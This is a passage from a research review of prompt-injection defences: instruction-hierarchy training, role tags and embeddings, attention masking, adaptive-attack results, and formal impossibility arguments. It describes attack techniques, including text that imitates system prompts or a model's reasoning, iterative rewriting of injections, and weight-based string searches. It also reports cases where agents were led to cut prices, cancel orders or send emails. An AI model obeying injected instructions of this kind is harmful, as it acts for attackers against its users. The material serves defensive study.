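| Robustness to people who revised their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
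| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

In the second row, the most demanding test, OpenAI hired 127 people to attack the models and paid bonuses for success. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, and the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When a second copy of the trained model checked each response for violations, the share of tasks on which anyone succeeded fell further, from 11.7% to 7.1%.

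The training also generalised to rules that a program cannot grade. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful as before.

The loss in chat quality is small but not negligible. OpenAI's web post about the dataset lists the drop from 71% to 66% under the heading "No capability regressions", along with a drop in a user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40.

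Performance did not change on conflicts between system and developer messages. A model that had learned the whole order of privilege should have improved there too, so this one may have mainly learned to distrust users, which would help only in the two kinds of conflict that involve a user. The remaining system-developer conflicts may also have been harder to judge.

### Conflicts without attacks

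Most of the lower-ranked messages in IH-Challenge are attacks, so a model trained on them may partly be learning what attacks look like. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) used training data with nothing hostile in it. The paper divides a task into goals, which the model should accomplish, and constraints, which limit how it does so. IH-Challenge and a similar dataset from NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals.

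The team filled this gap with 9,544 pairs of text-processing instructions. In each pair, either instruction can be applied to the message containing the other. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message tells it to swap capital and lowercase letters in the system message. The right response is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. If the two instructions trade places, the right response is the user's new message with its capital and lowercase letters swapped, so a model can't succeed by always favouring one type of instruction.

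Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on these pairs and tested them on four existing benchmarks. They measured conflict resistance, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. Average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Adding the pairs to part of NVIDIA's dataset raised it by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma compared with using that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed.

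These gains are impressive because the training data was so artificial, whereas the benchmarks included tool output, access rules and six languages. In one case, a user asked Qwen to analyse a software project whose README contained an installation command. The original model tried to run the command, while the trained model summarised the project and asked before installing anything.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues compare the higher-ranked instruction to a function and the lower-ranked message to the data it processes, which is close to how a parameterised query works. But their models may have learned a simpler rule, which is to apply the first instruction to whatever follows. That rule is always right in training, because the system message comes before the user's message in every training pair. It would also do well on the benchmarks, because system messages normally come before user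 messages, and user messages before the tool output they lead to. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models relied on position in this way. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues also did not test adaptive attacks.

A few fixed roles may also be too coarse for real agents. In a group chat, for example, administrators and ordinary members can all write user messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the privilege into the prompt instead. Each instruction gets a numbered tag, and the prompt starts with a rule that the lower number takes priority. In practice, the software around the model would assign the numbers.

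The researchers trained no models on this scheme, but they tested thirteen existing ones on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%.

These scores make the models look worse than they are, because a single mistake fails the whole task. Each coding task has about six style rules. A model that followed each rule 90% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in only 53% of tasks (0.9^6). But the models also had trouble with the hierarchy itself. When Zhang and colleagues added levels and conflicts while keeping the number of winning rules the same, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model.

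Changing the notation of the tags also affected scores, even though the ranking of the instructions stayed the same. With a second version of the tags, in which a higher number meant higher priority, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 points lower on coding, although some other models improved.

OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels, so success with trained role tags evidently does not carry over to new labels, as we would expect if a label gets its authority from training. GPT-5.4 partly made up for the lack of training by reasoning, since its coding score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with a lot of it. The numbered tags are also ordinary text that an attacker could type. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and assume that only trusted software assigns the tags.

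### Why fixed tests mislead

Most of these results come from fixed sets of conflicts or attacks, which can be misleading tests of a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly revised a text based on the result of the previous attempt. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

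Meta's version of SecAlign allowed only 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, to succeed, but an adaptive attack on the same tasks succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the adaptive attack worked in every case tested. Success rates also rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two defences that only change the prompt, one by marking trusted text with delimiters and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside text.

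A fixed test measures how a model handles known attacks, which were often devised against an older model. The defended model may also have been trained on similar attacks. But an attacker can keep trying new messages and needs only one to work. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. Anderson made the same point about break-in exercises in 1972.

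Against the defences that rely on training, the automated attacker mostly succeeded by writing text that imitated a system prompt. A model that relied on the reserved delimiters would have treated this text as data. StruQ in particular seems to have trained models to resist certain attacks without training them to rely on the delimiters.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and detailed feedback, and did not try to measure how much effort an attack required. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant may get only a few attempts and never see the result. So a defence that fails in these tests may still stop many real attacks.

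They also point to a better approach from image recognition, where the only training that gave meaningful robustness searched for strong attacks as it went along. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack in the search. IH-Challenge, which Nasr co-wrote, uses this approach. To test the result, Guo and colleagues froze the trained GPT-5-Mini and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but gradually got better. It improved considerably more slowly when a second copy of the model checked the responses.

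### Injection rates in 2026

OpenAI has since trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with the models that defend against it (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting and still completing their tasks. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. When people and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, people succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%.

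GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, like those Ye and colleagues studied, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

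OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement, with indirect injections succeeding 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a weaker result for another GPT-6 model. For Anthropic's models, VentureBeat reports figures from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reports one from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

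| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use without safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding without safeguards, within 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% |
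| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on the same attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, so Astra improved a lot there too. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November.

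Attack success rates depend heavily on what the model is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. A persistent attacker may succeed even when the rate per attempt is small. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and the true figures could be much lower, because some scenarios may resist every attack while others let attacks through repeatedly.

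In OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-6 Sol each resisted 99.99% of direct attacks by users, but 2.87% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because an agent has to use much of what its tools return and sometimes follow instructions in it.

### Roles or a longer list of attacks?

Attack recognition could explain much of this progress. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes teaching the model to "identify and be robust to prompt injection attempts", which fits attack recognition. The Gray Swan attacks were designed to make agents steal data, destroy files or move money. In another test, a message board contained instructions for the agent to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. This is a gain in safety, but a model could achieve it by refusing harmful requests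 wherever they appear. OpenAI also found new threats that could break its existing models as it scaled up the training of GPT-Red.

The results from Edelman and colleagues fit this explanation. In their tests, GPT-5.4 almost always carried out the harmless hidden tasks, even though OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. However, the tests also used imitation role tags, and OpenAI's training has become much stronger since GPT-5.4.

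Other results are hard to explain by attack recognition alone. The trained GPT-5-Mini resisted more attacks without refusing more of the matched harmless requests. The models trained on pairs of text-processing instructions became better at resisting injections, even though that training included no attacks. They must have learned something about which message to follow, though they could have learned to use the message's position rather than its role.

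A test using the text-processing pairs could distinguish these explanations. One instruction from each pair would go in a user message and the other in a tool result. Neither would look like an attack, and the user's task would give the model no reason to follow the tool's instruction. The user message would come first in some trials and the tool result in others. Both orders occur naturally in agent conversations, because users often send a new message after a tool returns a result.

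| Order of messages | Model that goes by role | Model that follows the first instruction | Model that follows the last instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, then tool | Follows the user | Follows the user | Follows the tool |
| Tool, then user | Follows the user | Follows the tool | Follows the user |

A model should get credit only if it follows the user's instruction both when it comes before the tool's and when it comes after. A model that chose purely by position would then score 0%, instead of the 50% it would score if each order counted separately. Swapping the two instructions between the user and the tool would also rule out a preference for one of the instructions.

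The model could still be using style as a cue, so the next step would be to let an adaptive attacker rewrite the tool's text. The attacker could make the text sound like a user, a developer or the model's own reasoning, but could not add real special tokens or change the harmless task. If the attacker's success rate rose as it tried more versions, the model would be relying at least partly on style. A rate that stayed near zero after a long search would be much better evidence of role perception than a low success rate on harmful injections.

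## Marking every token instead of the boundaries

A model can only learn to use the signals it receives, and a role tag is a weak signal because a command hidden in a long web page may come thousands of tokens after the tag. Several teams have therefore tried attaching the role to every token. The earliest attempts put visible marks in the text, and later ones changed the model's internal numbers, which an attacker who only writes text cannot do.

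### Marks in the text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed altering untrusted text and explaining the alteration in the system message. The team, at Microsoft, tested three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so "the weather in Paris" becomes "the^weather^in^Paris".
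- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The test set was 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection meant to make the model reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the injections worked. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not lower scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, although GPT-4 could mostly handle the encoded text.

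Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can type them. Simple datamarking leaves an injection without spaces unmarked. They suggest placing the marks at random and choosing a new mark for each request. A mark of five characters from a set of 20, for example, has 3.2 million possible values (20^5). Encoding can also fail if the code is easy to reverse. If the code is a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker could write the injection in it, and the software would convert the injection back into plain English.

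The marks may not work as labels at all. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a warning token into emails every eight characters. This seems to have helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, so the model was less likely to respond to it, and less by showing who wrote it.

These are also fixed tests on models from 2023. The delimiter defence that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks was a form of spotlighting, and human participants found another 265 successful attacks on it. Those results may not apply to datamarking or encoding.

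Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to in-band telephone signalling. They would prefer a separate channel for instructions but see no simple way to add one to existing models.

### A vector for each role

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that it looks up in a table. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends only on the token's role:

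e′ = e + r_role

Four role vectors mark system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The software that assembles the input chooses which one to add. An attacker's words cannot change that choice, just as they cannot change the gap in position numbers in position-enhanced fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and its new role vectors together on about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. In a second version of the data, some examples contained injections that the model had to ignore. The table shows the share of injections each model resisted, averaged across 17 kinds of injection.

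| Boundary markers | Role vectors | Ordinary training data | Training data with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | No | 24.8% | 90.0% |
| Plain text | Yes | 24.5% | 94.6% |
| Special tokens | No | 24.8% | 99.7% |
| Special tokens | Yes | 51.0% | 99.8% |

With ordinary training data, the role vectors had no effect on their own but doubled resistance when combined with special tokens. The reason for this difference is unclear, since every token carried its role in both cases. But the second row shows that a model can receive a role signal on every token and not use it.

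Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite injections against versions of Llama-3-8B. Role vectors raised the share of attacks the models resisted from 40% to 57%, from 13% to 35%, or from 65% to 70%, depending on the training data. Even with role vectors, between 30% and 65% of these attacks succeeded.

### Rotation instead of addition

The method in *ASIDE* leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees:

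e′ = Re

R is a rotation that training cannot change. It takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁).

To see how this differs from addition, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the embedding of "send" is (3, 1), and the role vector for data is (0.5, −0.5).

| | "send" as an instruction | "send" as data | Distance moved | Change in direction |
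|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (3, 1) | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 10 degrees |
| Rotation | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 4.5 | 90 degrees |

Adding this role vector changes a word's list of numbers only slightly, because the vector is short. Training could find a longer one but isn't guaranteed to, whereas the rotation is large from the start. Direction matters more than length because models rescale these lists to a standard size before using them. Both operations preserve the distances between data words, so the model doesn't have to relearn how the words relate. For example, if "weather" is (1, 2), it is 2.2 away from "send" before and after either change.

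The ASIDE team converted six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 51,800 examples with no attacks. They compared these with ordinary models given special tokens and a description of which part of the prompt was data, and with models that used the role vectors of Wu and colleagues. The table gives separation scores on SEP, the dataset of extra requests placed among the instructions or in the data.

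| Model | Special tokens | Role vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Rotation also made the models more resistant to injections, without training on attacks. On one benchmark of injections in ordinary text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. Other tests showed smaller improvements, and a test of following simple rules showed none. Usefulness changed little in most models.

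These results cast some doubt on the role vectors. Wu and colleagues had found that vectors plus special tokens doubled resistance after ordinary training. The ASIDE tests used similar injections and also included Llama 2 13B, but 44.2% of attacks on that model succeeded with role vectors and 45.3% without them. The two teams used different versions of the training data, which may explain the difference, but a benefit that depends on such details isn't very reliable.

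The ASIDE paper also trained probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were perfectly accurate at the start with either rotation or role vectors. In later layers, accuracy with role vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while accuracy with rotation stayed higher. The paper did not test adaptive attacks.

### The signal at every layer

If the signal fades, developers can keep adding it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give every layer its own set of role vectors. Before layer j processes a token's activations x_j, the model adds the vector for that layer and role:

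x′_j = x_j + s_(j, role)

For Llama-3.1-8B with three privilege levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model's total. Qwen's activations are much larger than Llama's, and the method worked poorly on Qwen until Kariyappa and Suh made the starting vectors five times as large.

They trained each model on examples with injections, using either imitation of good answers, as in StruQ, or preference training, as in SecAlign. Afterwards, handwritten injections succeeded at most 1% of the time however roles were marked, so those tests could not distinguish the marking methods. A stronger attack could distinguish them. It used the model's weights to search for a 100-token string that would make an injection work. The table shows how often it succeeded.

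| Model and training | Delimiters | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

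Only the way of marking roles differs within each row, which is good evidence that a stronger signal helps a model benefit more from the same training. The advantage over the next best method ranges from less than one and a half times to ninefold. The absolute rates are less informative because the search ran for only 50 or 200 steps, always aimed at the same short phrase, and became more effective the longer it ran. Kariyappa and Suh say that their defence offers no formal guarantee.

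### Marks on a frozen model

All of these methods also change the model's original weights, so training can improve the scores without using the new signal. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) avoids this by freezing the model, Qwen3.5-9B. Small added networks adjust the activations of marked tokens at every layer except the first, and unmarked text goes through the original model unchanged.

Penman trained the networks on tasks such as summarising a passage that contained a planted instruction. The target was the frozen model's answer to the same passage without that instruction. For comparison, Penman fine-tuned the model's weights on the same data, with special tokens around the passage or with no marker. The separation and utility scores again come from SEP.

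| Version | Separation | Utility | Successful hijacks in Tensor Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Frozen, one fixed vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Frozen, added networks | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

The model in the second row had no role marker but achieved almost the same separation as the others, so it must have been using other cues, such as the layout of the prompt. It also ignored many extra requests that it should have answered. A high separation score on such tests is therefore not evidence that a model uses its label.

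Freezing the weights prevents this shortcut, because the added networks can't make the model ignore requests in unmarked text. They could still learn to suppress anything that looks like an attack in marked text, since their adjustments depend on its content. But a fixed vector, which doesn't vary with the text, did nearly as well on separation, so most of the benefit seems to come from the mark itself.

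The method also did well on other fixed tests. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero when the software marked all tool output, while performance on ordinary tasks changed by at most one percentage point. The model could still quote marked text, and it reproduced all 500 test passages exactly.

Adaptive attacks were more successful. When another model rewrote the injections, 10.8% of them worked, compared with 97% on the unprotected model. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 tasks. After Penman trained the added networks against such attacks, the success rate fell to 14%.

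Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and limit how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. They add a role vector to each embedding, and a number B to the score that determines how much token i attends to token j:

score = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(role of i, role of j)

The first term is the usual comparison of the two tokens' contents. B starts as a large negative number when the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and training can then adjust it. For example, a B of −5 would multiply the untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by about 0.007.

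Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success near zero on four datasets, three of them unlike the training data, and say the defence also holds against attackers with access to the weights. However, a model that can barely attend to a web page can't summarise it. They avoided this problem in their training data by labelling only the planted instruction as untrusted and giving the surrounding document the same label as the user's text. Software that could place labels so precisely would already have found the injection and could delete it. They suggest that developers could label all outside content as untrusted, but a model trained on their data has not learned to use a whole document with that label.

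### A signal the model can ignore

An attacker who only writes text can't forge a role vector or a rotation, but the same is true of properly sanitised special tokens, and style still outweighed those in the role probes of Ye and colleagues. A new signal is one more piece of evidence about the source, and a model that already relies on style may give it little weight. Penman acknowledges a related limit, that the model's response to a mark depends partly on the marked text, which the attacker writes.

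A stronger signal makes this less likely. In the two-cue example, if the tag had been three times as large as the style instead of a third as large, the score in a conflict would have been +0.8 instead of −0.8 with the same training data. This may be why rotation helped even though the training contained no attacks. But the style of a whole web page is also a strong signal, and an attacker can keep adjusting it.

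One proposed remedy is to introduce the role signal during pretraining, so that the model learns to use it while it is still learning to identify speakers by style. Developers would then train the model on text whose style and role disagree, such as a user's request written like an encyclopedia entry, or a web page written like a user's request. Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. Pretraining would mostly pair the signal with matching styles, so it would do little to make the model rely on the signal over style. Training on mismatches alone has to overcome habits the model formed in pretraining, and may only teach it to judge style more finely.

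The models in these studies all got their role signals after pretraining. Wu and colleagues list adding them during pretraining as future work. This could be worthwhile, since Gao and colleagues used web addresses to show that labels from pretraining can influence a finished model. The main difficulty is that ordinary web text doesn't come with roles. Developers would have to invent labels, perhaps based on who wrote each passage, or generate many artificial conversations.

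There is better evidence for training on mismatches from another experiment, in which Penman trained marks that meant "this code is in Python", or in one of three other languages, and put them on code in a different language. When asked which language a marked snippet was in, the model named the mark's language 100% of the time. When asked to copy a marked snippet, it rewrote the program in the mark's language 97% of the time. So training can make a mark override very strong evidence in the text. Unlike an injection, however, these snippets were not written to defeat the mark.

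### Testing whether a model uses the signal

Researchers can test whether a model uses its role signal by changing the signal but not the words, then changing the style but not the signal. The table shows what a model should do with the same harmless command in each case.

| Style of the command | Role signal | Model that goes by the signal | Model that goes by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a user | Data | Ignores it | Follows it |
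| Like a user | User | Follows it | Follows it |
| Like a web page | Data | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Like a web page | User | Follows it | Ignores it |

Real models will probably fall somewhere between the last two columns, so the useful measure is how much more or less often the model obeys after each change.

Two teams have done the first half of this test. The ASIDE team gave planted requests the unrotated embeddings of instructions, and the model carried out almost twice as many of them. Wu and colleagues gave outside data the user's role vector and measured how well the model resisted a simple injection.

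| Training data | No role vectors | Correct vectors | User's vector on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 64.4% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| Conversations with attacks | 83.7% | 87.0% | 76.9% |

In both studies, the signal affected behaviour. But in the first row, using the wrong vector removed only about a third of the improvement. The special tokens still marked the text as data, which may explain some of the remaining improvement, and training with role vectors may also have changed how the model used other cues. Neither study also varied the style of the command, so the results don't show whether the signal or the style had more influence.

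A model can also pass this test and remain vulnerable. Removing Penman's marks restores the original model exactly, so the marks must affect behaviour. But before the extra training, an attacker with the weights could defeat them on most tasks. Models should therefore also be tested against adaptive attacks.

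## The argument that labels in the input cannot be a security boundary

Better training and stronger signals have made prompt injection rarer, but a security boundary has to meet a higher standard. It should hold against every text an attacker could send, and its builders should be able to establish this before anyone attacks it. The following argument concludes that no label in the input can meet that standard:

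1. A label in the input affects behaviour only through the model that reads it.
2. The model learned this effect in training, and the effect is a matter of degree.
3. Other cues, such as writing style, can have the same effect.
4. Outsiders control some of those cues.
5. An attacker can keep trying new texts.

Therefore, the label cannot guarantee that the model will treat outside text as its developers intended.

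The premises imply only that a model's developers cannot promise it will respond correctly to every text anyone ever sends it, although it could still do so.

### Blocking influence by construction

Ordinary role tags take effect only through the model's own processing, but a designer can build a label that software enforces. In a standard transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) uses this fact to hide marked text from the rest of the input, with software setting the attention from every unmarked token to every marked token to zero in all layers. At the start, an unmarked token's numbers depend only on that token. If they don't depend on the marked words in one layer, they can't depend on them in the next, because the only route, attention, is blocked. This proof covers every possible marked text, including untested ones. Only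 the marked text's length and position can still affect the unmarked tokens.

That guarantee doesn't rely on training, but if a web page cannot influence the model, the model cannot summarise it. A useful assistant needs a partial barrier, and its direction matters. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives each token a trust level and lets it attend only to tokens at its own level or below. This rule resembles the one for reading files in multi-level security and can stop low-trust tokens from picking up secrets. But as written, it lets high-trust tokens attend to low-trust ones, which is the route a prompt injection takes.

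Other designs reduce the influence of outside text without eliminating it. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains gates on the model's attention to distinguish trusted text, untrusted text and the chat template. Zhang and colleagues call their trained attention bias a "physical-level separation", but a finite bias still leaves some attention. These designs may work well, but their effect is also learned and a matter of degree.

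A designer could also let a page affect the wording of a summary but not the choice of actions. That requires computing the two separately, as in the dual-model pattern.

### Making the other cues negligible

The role probes and the imitation attacks are the main evidence that other cues, such as style, can have the same effect as a tag. Ye and colleagues found that replacing a two-word phrase typical of a model's reasoning cut the success of attacks that imitated this reasoning by 19%. Averaged over several hundred attacks, the imitations scored higher as reasoning than the model's genuine reasoning.

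Training may have since made style much less influential. In the two-cue example, complete training on conflicts reduced the weight on style to exactly zero. If the same happened in a real model for every cue that outsiders control, the argument would no longer apply to that model.

Nothing known rules this out, but it would be very hard to confirm. Suppose a model resists 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a large collection. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the same test about 5% of the time (0.999^3000), so resisting all 3,000 is only fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. The result is also evidence only about attacks from that collection, as with any fixed test.

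Developers could instead try to keep outsiders from using the cues, for example by having another model rewrite every web page in a neutral style. But the rewriting model would be exposed to the attacker's text, and a neutral style does not remove false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. A model could recognize that the email is from a stranger and still not know whether the department head approved the refund.

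### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attack on a model has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that n attacks all fail is 0.999^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, developers would need a failure rate of about 0.001% per attempt, a hundred times lower.

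As with the rates for GPT-6 Astra, real attempts are not independent. For example, one user in 1,000 might have a setup on which the attack always succeeds, while the rest are safe. Repeated attacks on a single user would then have a 0.1% chance of ever succeeding, but an attacker who tried 1,000 different users once each would still do about as well as in the table.

Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker learns from failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its user had asked only for tasks such as summaries, and the attacker wanted it to send an email. Fixed attack emails worked 0.67% of the time. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to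 45 attempts in each.

Persistence accounts for only part of that increase, since the attacking model's first email already worked 61.4% of the time. The model had read the assistant's instructions and had detailed advice on what to write, so it knew more than most real attackers do. Developers can limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious emails, but that protection comes from software outside the model.

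### Formal impossibility results

Several papers from 2026 offer proofs that some kind of perfect protection is impossible. What they show about labels depends on their assumptions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove the simplest result. Suppose two situations look identical to an agent, but an action is appropriate in one and serves an attacker in the other. If the agent acts with probability p, it carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 30% of refund requests whose approval it can't verify pays 30% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 70% of the genuine ones.

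The theorem also applies to a person or a conventional program with the same information. It stops applying if the agent can check with the head of the department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment contains such a pair of situations. Their result concerns claims that nobody can verify, so it would still hold for a model that obeyed role tags perfectly.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) address labels more directly in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and attention, with no enforced separation, and use the result to decide on actions. They prove that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory. A meaning can be expressed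 in unlimited ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so correct behaviour in training does not imply correct behaviour on the rest.

This shows that finite training cannot provide a guarantee, though it doesn't show that every trained model fails. The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every instruction on every web page, however worded, would satisfy it.

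Another part of the proof concerns how well anyone could recover the source of a text from the model's internal representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The embeddings of single tokens must overlap, because "send" has the same embedding in a system message as on a web page. In later layers, a token's representation can carry information from the role tags, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. They also treat role markers as forgeable, but properly sanitised special tokens aren't.

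*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sketches a proof of a similar conclusion, that attackers can fool any purely learned separation of commands and data with non-zero probability. The proof assumes that no trusted component attaches and verifies information about the input's source. The probability could also be too small to matter.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Imagine that prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and that the model responds safely only to those below 0.5. A wrapper that preserves usefulness leaves every safe prompt alone, so 0.49 and 0.499 stay where they are. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites, 0.5 must stay where it is too, and the model does not respond to it safely. The computer-checked proof extends this reasoning to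 much more general spaces. But a filter that rejects some prompts avoids the problem, because it does not treat similar prompts similarly. The theorem also excludes training and changes to the model's architecture, so it has little bearing on role tags.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, makes the broadest claim about labels. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The record of broken defences supports this conjecture, but no one has proved it for every model.

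### People and phishing

People often judge sources by how their messages look or sound, as the secretary did who followed a phishing email. Many customers recognise their bank's website by its logo and layout, which are easy to copy. Companies function despite these mistakes, so perhaps a model that usually identifies sources correctly is good enough.

The comparison seems to support controls outside the model, because companies don't rely only on employees to spot fraud. They may require a second signature for a large payment, or a call to a phone number already on file. These checks can work even when the first employee believes the email.

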